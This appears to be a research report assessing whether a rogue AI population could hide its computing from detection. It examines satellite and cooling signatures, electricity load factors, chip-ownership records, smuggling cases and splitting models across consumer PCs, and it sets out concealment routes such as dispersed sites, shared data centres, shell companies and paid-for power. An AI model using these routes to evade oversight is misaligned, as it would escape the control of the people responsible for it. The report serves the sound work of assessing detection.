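Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, asked when an international AI agreement would become unenforceable because the forbidden clusters were too small to find. They looked at the cooling equipment that clusters of different sizes would need and how many other buildings have the same equipment.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, drawing 10 megawatts, would typically have cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. They stand on the ground in tall rows, unlike the smaller rooftop versions on some commercial buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd.

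Even so, 3% of a million smaller buildings is 30,000, so an analyst would have to judge the size of the towers and not just notice them. There might not be many towers, either. Each fan at the Omaha building handles about 15 megawatts, so a single fan of that size could cool the whole cluster. Someone who examined the site carefully could see the mismatch between the building and its cooling, but it would be much less conspicuous than the long rows of equipment at Abilene.

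Standard designs for a 1-megawatt cluster of 1,000 H100s use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Each can remove several hundred tons of heat (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts), so one or two could be enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of all commercial floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody would find such a chiller remarkable.

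A hundred H100s and their cooling fit inside a 12-metre container. One commercial product of this size has two to six cooling units between its server racks, connected to outdoor condensers that look like those of any air conditioner with the same capacity. Packaged air conditioners of this type serve 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a cluster this small has no distinctive sign on the outside. The cluster could also be placed inside an existing building instead of a container.

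Photographs from drones and aeroplanes are sharper and can show a building from the side, but they can't show whether an ordinary air conditioner is cooling computers either. Microphones and vibration sensors could pick up fans and compressors, but someone would have to place them near the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

A thousand busy agents running a large model need between 112 and 720 kilowatts, depending on the chips. That is less than the one megawatt at which a cluster already resembles a hotel.

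### How firm is the 10-megawatt line?

The main test behind the 10-megawatt threshold comes from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published Data Center Classifier, a program that uses satellite images to identify data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

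The result fits the cooling analysis well, but it doesn't show exactly how large a data centre must be for the program to recognise it. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. It could also be lower, because four sites are too few to prove much. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

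The perfect score above 10 megawatts has a similar problem, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites that large were in the sample. If there were only ten, a program that normally missed a quarter of them would have about a 6% chance of recognising all ten. A perfect score on a hundred would be very strong evidence that the program rarely misses large sites.

They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and that rate matters a great deal in a search. Recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than finding an unknown one among all the buildings in a country. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so if a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to check thousands of ordinary buildings. The score for Clymer's program measures recognition, which probably explains how it could be so high while the Federation of American Scientists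 doubts that anyone can find data centres from scratch.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis from open research. The analysis shows that a cluster of that size can be detected, but it doesn't establish the minimum detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller clusters, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't disclose.

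Cooling equipment can be visible from outside at a site of not much more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists a site with 16 megawatts of computer power and the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. Epoch's researchers could count 17 cooling units on the roof of one building before it was finished, although they knew what they were looking at.

The evidence suggests that a careful analyst looking at the right place could recognise an ordinary data centre of roughly 10 megawatts or more. Some clusters above that size might still go unnoticed.

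### Clusters that somebody is hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide, but stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain because few people have studied it.

"Cannot rule out" means only that such sites could exist, not that any do or that most attempts to hide one would succeed. It is hard to measure how often hidden data centres go undetected, because nobody has recorded the successful ones. But the range is large enough to matter. NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per chip for a large model on H200s, so 10,000 to 100,000 of those chips could run about 14,000 to 140,000 busy agents.

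Satellite images are only one way to look for hidden clusters. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest combining ordinary and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites and information from suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips. They accept that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find this way. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart add spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and rate these human sources as highly feasible within a year.

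Human sources could find sites that look ordinary from above, but are less useful for smaller sites. A small cluster employs fewer people and attracts less local attention, so fewer people could talk about it.

### A rogue AI is not a state

Most of this research asks whether a government could break an international agreement by running a secret cluster. A government has land, power stations, soldiers and loyal engineers. It can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, punish people who talk and refuse to let inspectors in. Some of the concealment methods Scher and Thiergart consider would need military resources, which a rogue AI wouldn't have.

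A rogue AI would need people to do the physical work, whether it dealt with them directly or through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who is in charge. Somebody has to sign a lease, install the electrical supply, unpack the servers and replace parts that fail. At 10 megawatts, the project would probably also need building permits, a large grid connection and a contractor who can install industrial cooling. Suspicious investigators could question these people and get a warrant to enter the building, which is much easier than inspecting a secret site in a hostile country.

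A dedicated cluster would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, about two-thirds of it for servers and networking. At that price, a 10-megawatt cluster would cost about $380 million, a 1-megawatt cluster $38 million and a 100-kilowatt cluster $3.8 million. Small sites may cost more or less per watt, but the larger clusters would still cost far more in total. Plenty of small businesses spend $3.8 million, but very few new companies with no known founders can spend $380 million without anyone asking where the money came from.

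The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and satellites are most useful during construction. A rogue AI that needed a large new building would have to keep its human helpers cooperative and unsuspecting, or at least quiet, throughout. Setting up a container, or a few racks in an existing building, would take much less time.

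For these reasons, the finding that sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents can be hidden probably overstates what a rogue AI could hide. A rogue AI with a government's protection could hide more, but the government would then have some control over the machines.

In other ways, a rogue AI would have an easier time than a state. If an agreement required countries to declare their data centres, an undeclared one would be suspicious as soon as anyone found it. No such agreement is in force, and companies are building data centres all over the world, so a rogue cluster wouldn't need to be hidden if it could pass for a legitimate business. Epoch AI can often estimate how much power a site uses without knowing who uses the computers, because the contracts are secret.

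Witnesses might not recognise anything unusual either. An engineer on a government's secret project may know that it breaks an agreement and decide to report it, but an electrician who connects ten racks for a small software company has nothing to report. The electrician could be an excellent witness if investigators already suspected the company, but would be unlikely to prompt the investigation.

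A rogue population also has less reason than a state to put all its hardware in one place, because inference is much easier to spread out than training. It could draw more than 10 megawatts in total while each building drew far less. Each extra site would add a landlord, more bills and another chance of a mistake, but none of these would be visible in a satellite image.

Owned servers don't need a building of their own. Many companies put theirs in shared data centres, which provide space, power and cooling to dozens of customers. A satellite image would show a large data centre that was already known, and the heat from all the customers' servers would leave through the same cooling equipment. The operator would know which racks each customer rented and usually how much power they drew, but would rarely have a reason to ask what the servers were doing.

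## What do electricity and chip records reveal about smaller clusters?

Satellite images aren't much help in finding clusters below about 10 megawatts, so investigators have to rely on electricity meters, sales records and witnesses. These have exposed thousands of illegal cryptocurrency mines and several large chip-smuggling schemes. But those cases involved stolen electricity or broken export laws, which wouldn't be true of a rogue AI population that paid its bills and bought its chips legally.

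### A load that stays up all night

A cluster running AI agents may use as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at noon, whereas an office uses most of its electricity while people are in it. A utility could look for what Koopmanschap and Barten describe as a high, continuous load that barely changes over the day.

Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is a customer's average load divided by its highest load. Suppose an office block draws 200 kilowatts for ten hours a day and 30 kilowatts for the other fourteen. Its average is about 100 kilowatts, so its load factor is about 0.5. A cluster of 100 H100s that draws 100 kilowatts all the time has a load factor close to 1. Both customers use about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day, so their monthly totals would be about the same. The utility would need half-hourly readings from a smart meter to see the difference.

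Plenty of ordinary customers also have flat loads. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's examples with the estimate of 1.4 agents per H200.

| Cluster | Steady load | Busy agents on a large model (H200s) | Ordinary customers with a similar load | Data centres above this load, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 8 kW | 11 | A small shop with several freezers | No estimate |
| 100 GPUs | 100 kW | 140 | Businesses with a lot of refrigeration or telephone equipment | 10,000–30,000 |
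| 1,000 GPUs | 1 MW | 1,400 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | No direct estimate |
| 10,000 GPUs | 10 MW | 14,000 | Paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses | 335–1,325 |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for the largest sites was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese data centres. The study also predates most of the AI building boom.

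Cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Some mining companies, including CleanSpark and MARA, are converting their grid connections to AI use, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). A site could switch from mining to AI without much change in its electricity use.

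Koopmanschap and Barten write that a steady load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with those of millions of American commercial customers, but there can't be millions of customers with such a load. A customer who draws 100 kilowatts all year uses 876,000 kilowatt-hours, so two million of them would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 1,500 that all American commercial customers use. The government table that Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts buildings, not electrical loads. The number of steady 100-kilowatt customers is probably in the tens or hundreds of thousands, still far too many to investigate one by one.

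A single eight-GPU server uses about as much electricity as six or seven average American homes. A utility that examined its household customers' electricity use could pick it out, although a heated greenhouse or a badly adjusted heat pump might look similar. In an office or a shop, the server's electricity use would probably look ordinary.

Training at this scale can also look ordinary. Ansari gives BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as an example of the distinctive power use of a large training run. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Many utility customers use that much, though the load might be distinctive to someone who already knew it came from computers.

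### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a region has 10,000 customers with flat loads, and one of them is a rogue cluster. The utility has software that always flags a rogue cluster but also flags 1% of the innocent customers. It would flag about 100 innocent sites along with the rogue one, so each flagged site would have only about a 1% chance of being the right one. (The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, because nobody has published a measured one.)

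One inspector visiting one site each working day could check 101 sites in about five months, which would be little effort if investigators knew the cluster was there. But if only one region in fifty had a rogue cluster and nobody knew which, inspectors would have to visit about 5,000 innocent sites to find it.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Software might learn to exclude a cold-storage warehouse because its compressors switch on and off, or a paper mill because it shuts down for maintenance. An ordinary data centre that serves AI models would be much harder to exclude, because its computers do the same work as a rogue population's.

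Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with satellite images, which they consider independent sources of evidence. If they were independent and each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, both would flag only about one of the 10,000. But a cold-storage warehouse, like a data centre, has a flat electrical load for the same reason that it has a lot of cooling equipment. Many of the sites flagged from electricity records would therefore also be flagged from satellite images, and the list would shrink much less than if the two sources were independent.

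A better second test might be to compare the load with the customer's business. A utility could reasonably call a furniture shop that draws 100 kilowatts at 4 a.m. The test would help least with customers that describe themselves as computing companies, which is how a company that owns a cluster would most naturally describe itself.

### How Malaysia finds illegal mines

Malaysia has spent years searching for illegal cryptocurrency mines, many of them about the size of a small AI cluster. ChinaTechNews.com reports that, according to figures the deputy home minister gave parliament, the authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people between 2022 and May 2026. The energy ministry has linked about $1.1 billion in losses over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites.

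That comes to about 25 machines per raid. A mining machine commonly draws around 3 kilowatts, so an average raid would have shut down a load of about 75 kilowatts. The financial losses suggest a similar size, averaging about $79,000 per site, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would run a 90-kilowatt load for a year. Malaysia found thousands of these sites even though they are too small to recognise from space.

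Stolen electricity seems to be the main reason. The miners typically bypassed their meters or tapped the power lines. A utility can detect this without knowing what the electricity is for, by comparing the amount leaving a neighbourhood transformer with the total on the customers' meters. If the transformer supplies 300 kilowatts and the meters account for only 220, somebody is probably taking most of the missing 80 without paying, since cables normally lose only a little.

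Recent raids fit this explanation. In July 2026, police and the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), seized 75 machines in Teluk Intan (Bernama, *Polis rampas 75 mesin lombong bitcoin haram di Teluk Intan*, 2026). Police raided two other operations that month (The Star, *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft*, 2026). In Kota Kinabalu, officers found the cables and equipment that miners had used to tap the electricity supply (The Star, *Over RM100,000 in crypto mining assets seized in Kota Kinabalu*, 2026). Police seized another 48 machines in November and again stressed the illegal connections (Awani, *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*).

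These cases are good evidence that electricity theft can expose a 75-kilowatt site. They help little in judging whether a utility would notice the same site if its operator paid for the power, because the campaign targets theft and police would have little reason to raid a paying customer.

There were also few arrests. Even if every arrest came from a different raid, about 2,400 raids ended without one. Police were much better at finding machines than the people behind them, and a rogue AI might be even harder to trace from a room full of servers.

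### When the operator pays the bill

Illegal miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost. For an AI cluster, the hardware costs far more. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-kilowatt cluster would use about $114,000 of electricity a year, or 3% of the $3.8 million it might cost to build. Anyone who can afford the chips has little reason to risk stealing the power. If the operator pays for the electricity, comparing the transformer's output with customers' meter readings, which exposes thieves, would show no missing power.

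The utility might still learn something when the customer first asks for a connection. A large new load may require a bigger transformer or a new cable, so the customer has to tell the utility how much power it wants and where. An engineer may ask what the power is for, and can do so months before any servers arrive. But a former factory might already have a large enough supply, so a company that moved into one wouldn't need to ask for more.

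Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator could also keep the load out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity. But fuel suppliers and neighbours could still notice the generators, which need fuel deliveries or a gas connection and make noise.

Even a cooperative utility with excellent meters would therefore have trouble starting a search. But if investigators already suspected a company, they could use its electricity records to estimate how many chips it was running and when it had added more.

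### Who owns the world's AI chips?

Another way to look for hidden clusters is to subtract the AI chips with a known owner from the number that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixed group of other owners.

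The total is probably measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as around 5% of the total, so the total must have been about 20 million. Newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent each, so there could be considerably fewer physical chips.

Epoch AI traced chips to their owners through estimates, not by following individual chips. According to its methodology, it estimated total sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue, then divided them among owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. It concluded that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing.

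Most of the remaining chips aren't missing. Epoch AI lists neoclouds, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary companies among the other owners. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. If all of it powered H100s, they would make up about a quarter of the 3.36 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the error corrected in April was just as large. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "other" category, which inflated it by about a million H100-equivalents. The unexplained remainder may therefore reflect errors in the estimates more than hidden hardware.

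Figures like these are too coarse to reveal smaller clusters. A hundred H100s are 0.0005% of the total, and even 10,000 are only 0.05%. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which can run a small but capable model.

Chips with a known owner can still have a rogue user. When an AI company rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. A rogue AI population that rented from Microsoft would be running on chips known to belong to Microsoft.

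### How many chips go astray?

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can leave official channels. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing.

Public allegations cover only about 300,000 of them. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It checked the result against a separate estimate based on how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many each one sells. The two estimates overlap, but both are very uncertain.

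Trade records can also expose smuggling on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A cluster worth $3.8 million would be about a thousandth of that $3.2 billion gap.

### The warehouse of dummy servers

One of the largest smuggling cases began with charges against three people in March 2026. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor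 pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, links the three defendants to the manufacturer Super Micro, which one of them co-founded.

Prosecutors say that when Super Micro's compliance team came to inspect the servers in August 2025, the real ones had already gone to China, so the conspirators had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

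Before the US Commerce Department's own inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun has since pleaded guilty and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large.

The indictment says the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips. Anyone comparing the company's orders with its data centres could have seen that something was wrong. An order for 100 chips wouldn't stand out in this way, because they would fit in a few racks.

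The case also shows that inspectors can be fooled if they only count boxes and read serial numbers. Asking to see the servers running would make them much harder to fool.

Like the Malaysian miners, these smugglers were breaking a law that investigators already enforced. Domestic sales get less scrutiny. In another case, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 of these chips from Lenovo, which told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork.

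If Hsu had kept and run the chips in Texas, there would have been no export investigation. A rogue AI that bought chips through a company with false papers might still be committing fraud, but someone would have to check the papers to discover it.

### Suppliers, landlords and technicians

Each of these schemes needed people to handle the equipment, and any of them could have told someone about it. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, from Covering Katy, describes workers at a New Jersey warehouse who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. An undercover agent watched them on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

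Suppliers are well placed to notice a strange customer. In one prosecution, the alleged buyer was an estate agency called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never completed a property deal. Epoch AI lists that case at 400 older A100 chips, equal to only 126 H100s, so a fairly small purchase can come to light. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the buyer installed the equipment properly, but an order for a hundred chips might not lead to a visit.

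Sellers also have to find customers, which makes them easier to investigate than buyers who keep quiet. Reporters learned of some Chinese deals by contacting dealers, and Epoch AI's list includes a deal for just six chips. A rogue AI that bought smuggled chips would risk dealing with a seller who talks to journalists or the police. An ordinary distributor would have much less to hide, but also less reason to be suspicious.

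Landlords usually see a tenant's equipment only when something goes wrong. Yahya reported in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* (2026) that some landlords in Malaysia received claims for hundreds of thousands of ringgit from TNB, the electricity utility, after their tenants mined bitcoin. A landlord who has heard about such claims has a good reason to inspect the property. But a tenant who pays for the electricity would not cause a claim, and the landlord might see no problem.

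Technicians see more, because somebody has to replace failed parts. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that in July 2026, police arrested a manager and two technicians who allegedly ran mining machines at four premises. Police seized 71 machines, which would draw a little over 200 kilowatts at 3 kilowatts each. The same power could run a thousand agents on a large model using B300 GPUs.

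*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives whistleblower channels, espionage and the tracking of chip shipments its highest rating for technological readiness. Governments could start using all of these now, but the rating doesn't measure how many hidden clusters these methods would find. Few people may be in a position to report a smaller cluster. If the Johor operation is a guide, only three might regularly see the machines running a thousand agents.

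## Can a capable model run on scattered consumer devices?

A good gaming computer can hold a complete copy of a small but capable model, so a rogue population could run independent agents on many scattered computers. It could also split a much larger model across them, with each device holding some of the layers. But over home connections, the split model would generate roughly one token a second and would stall whenever a device switched off.

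### A whole model on each device

If every device has its own copy of the model, the devices don't need fast links to one another. The amount of memory on each graphics card matters most.

Steam, an online store for PC games, surveys its customers' hardware every month. According to TechRadar (2026), 36% of the computers surveyed in July 2026 had at least 16 GB of graphics memory and 47% had 8 GB or less. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* gives the share of cards with exactly 16 GB as 25.9%. The table compares these shares with the requirements of Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba's small model.

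| Graphics memory | Share of surveyed computers | Does Qwen3.8-27B fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or less | 47% | No, only much smaller models do |
| Between 8 and 16 GB | About 17% | Barely, on 12 GB cards, at 2 to 3 bits per parameter |
| 16 GB | 26% | Yes, at 2 to 3 bits |
| More than 16 GB | About 10% | Yes, at 4 bits |

The 16 GB row depends on unusually heavy compression. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2*, a version with about 2.5 bits per parameter, has 10.15 GB of weights. A conversation of 27,000 tokens adds 1.8 GB, for a total of about 12 GB. Its developers found no measurable loss on tests of common sense, science and coding. But these tests don't measure performance over hours of work, when an agent has many more chances to make a small mistake and build on it.

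The survey probably overstates how many people own large cards. HotHardware suspects a sampling quirk, because the most common model is still the RTX 3060, a 12 GB card two generations old. The share of 16 GB cards was only 6.8% in August 2025, and it seems unlikely that so many people bought new ones within a year. The survey also covers only PC gamers, and most office computers have no separate graphics card.

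Where Qwen3.8-27B does fit, it is a capable agent. According to Alibaba's official page for the model, it scored 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work and is closer to what Palisade's agents had to do, it scored 73.0 and Opus scored 78.2. These scores are for the original model, not the heavily compressed one.

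In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single top gaming card matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Gaming cards are also fast enough. The technology blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 112 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, which costs about $800 used, and at 44 on a 16 GB card. That model is fast because it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but it never produced a working copy in Palisade's tests. A later Intelligibberish post lists Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that uses all its parameters for every token, at just over 30 tokens a second on a 24 GB card.

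Laptops and phones are much less useful. Khan's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals 8 GB GPUs Are Declining* reports that the most common graphics chip on Steam in September 2025 was the laptop version of the RTX 4060, which has only 8 GB of graphics memory. A laptop with 32 GB of ordinary memory could hold Qwen3.8-27B, but that memory is slow. If it transfers 100 GB a second and each token requires reading 10 GB of weights, the model is limited to about 10 tokens a second. Phones can run Gemma 4 E2B, which needs about 1.5 GB. A model that small might sort messages or fill in forms, but it is poorly suited to hacking a server.

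A 16 GB card has room for one agent, or a few with short conversations. A thousand agents working at once would therefore need several hundred to a thousand suitable computers, compared with 38 to 125 H100s. People also switch their computers off. If the average gaming computer is on for six hours a day, running a thousand agents around the clock could take up to 4,000 computers, and the agents would have to keep moving unfinished work between them.

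### Why a split model is slow

The largest open-weight models don't fit on any gaming card. Qwen lists open models with 397 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the smaller of these takes up about 200 GB, or 10 GB on each of 20 devices. The larger would need 120 devices with 10 GB free.

Language models consist of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each of 20 devices holds three. The first device turns the latest token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, runs it through its three layers and sends the result to the second device. Each later device can't start until it receives the previous one's output. The last device picks the next token and sends it back to the first, because the model needs that token to work out the following one.

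Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give the time to write k tokens on N devices as:

k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

Here t₀ is the calculation time per token and t₁ is the delay between one device and the next. With 20 devices and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the 19 hops between devices take 0.95 seconds. Sending the new token back to the first device takes another 0.05 seconds, so each token takes one second even if the calculation is instant.

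Very little data moves in that second. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each is about 16 KB, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can send in 1.3 milliseconds. The rest of each hop is the time signals take to travel the distance and pass through routers, so more bandwidth would barely help.

At one token a second, a model produces 86,400 tokens a day. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe produces 5 million a day, about 58 times as many. A 2,000-token piece of reasoning, which isn't long for a current model, would take 33 minutes at one token a second.

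### The Petals experiments

Researchers have built systems that split a model across several computers, so that volunteers can run models too large for their own machines. The best known is Petals, which Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) used to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs, and most had gaming or workstation graphics cards. Together they generated 0.83 tokens a second.

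A later paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), tested the effect of delay directly by splitting the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 across three servers. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second left the speed unchanged at 2.29 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed to 1.57. Each token therefore took 0.2 seconds longer, which matches the delay from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user's machine through the three servers and back.

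Bandwidth matters more when an agent reads. The model already has the text, so it can process many tokens together, but each token's hidden state has to cross every hop. The average input in Artificial Analysis' recordings of coding agents is 27,000 tokens, which amounts to about 440 MB per hop. Sending that takes 35 seconds at 100 megabits per second and three minutes at 20. The devices can pass the text along in portions so that the transfers overlap, and they only need to process new text, but an agent that opened several long files would still spend a lot of time waiting.

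### More agents, but no faster

In the 20-device example, each device is idle for most of every second and can use that time to work for other agents. Once the first device has passed on one agent's hidden state, it can start on another's. Each agent still generates one token a second, so a hundred agents together generate a hundred tokens a second.

Adding more agents eventually saturates the connections between devices. A hundred agents would send about 13 megabits per second over each hop, so an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would allow roughly 150 tokens per second across all agents combined. Each device also has to store its share of every agent's cache.

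Measurements show a similar pattern. When eight users shared a 12-server Petals system with long delays, each ran about 20% slower than a single user, so total speed rose more than sixfold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a faster successor called BloomBee, described in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three high-end gaming cards, with links slowed to 20 megabits per second to imitate a poor home connection. BloomBee produced 67 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests, 1.76 times as many as Petals, but only about two per request. The machines were in one cluster, so the test probably left out most of the delay between distant homes. Chen and colleagues intend BloomBee for jobs where nobody is waiting for the answer, such as processing a large pile of documents.

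It helps to split a model across fewer devices. BloomBee generated tokens 21.6% faster over the same slow links when it moved its cache into ordinary memory and used two cards instead of three, because this removed a hop. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is likewise designed to use as few devices per chain as possible and to keep each chain within one region.

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on seven gaming cards in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, although they describe the machines as volunteer nodes. In one test, Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. The model, Qwen3-32B, would have fit whole on any one of those cards if stored at 4 bits per weight. Researchers have also tried ordinary office machines. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes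 a way to split models across PCs with built-in Intel graphics. It does not compare its method with Petals or Parallax because they use different hardware.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding can reduce the number of trips through the chain. A small draft model guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip. On ordinary servers this makes a model two to three times faster, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

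It could help even more when most of the time is spent waiting for data to travel between devices. Suppose the draft model guesses eight tokens per trip and four are right. Sending the hidden states for eight tokens takes about 10 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second, so a trip through the 20 devices takes 1.2 seconds. That yields four tokens per trip, or about 3.3 a second. Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.59 times, with about four tokens accepted per trip. But they used data-centre GPUs with extremely fast links and models of 8 billion parameters, so their tests don't show how well this works between homes.

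Guessing also multiplies the data sent on every hop, which is a problem when many agents share the chain. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 requests, BloomBee turned guessing off on every simulated link of 500 megabits per second or slower. Over home connections, a split model could therefore serve a few agents a little faster or many agents slowly, but would struggle to do both.

*Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that might break the one-trip-at-a-time limit. The system guesses the next token and sends it in while the previous one is still passing through the chain, so each device works on a different token of the same text. If every guess were right, the 20-device chain would produce a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second. After a wrong guess, the system has to discard the tokens behind it and start the chain again. If 80%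 of guesses were right, the average would be about four tokens a second.

Yu and colleagues report speedups with a moderate number of stages. However, their method bases its guesses on results from several depths of the large model. On scattered devices, those results would also have to cross the internet, which would use up some of the time saved.

### What happens when a device switches off

A chain is only as reliable as all its devices together. If each of 20 devices is available 90% of the time, all 20 are available only 12% of the time. Putting each part of the model on three devices would raise this to 98%, but would take 60 devices. (This assumes that the devices fail independently, which isn't quite true of home computers in one time zone, since many people go to bed at about the same time.)

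Most serving software can't handle a device failure. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) explains that programs such as vLLM are designed for a fixed set of machines, so one failure stops the whole chain. The failed device's part of every agent's cache is lost too. The model can still give correct answers without the cache, as *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) notes, but it has to redo the lost computation.

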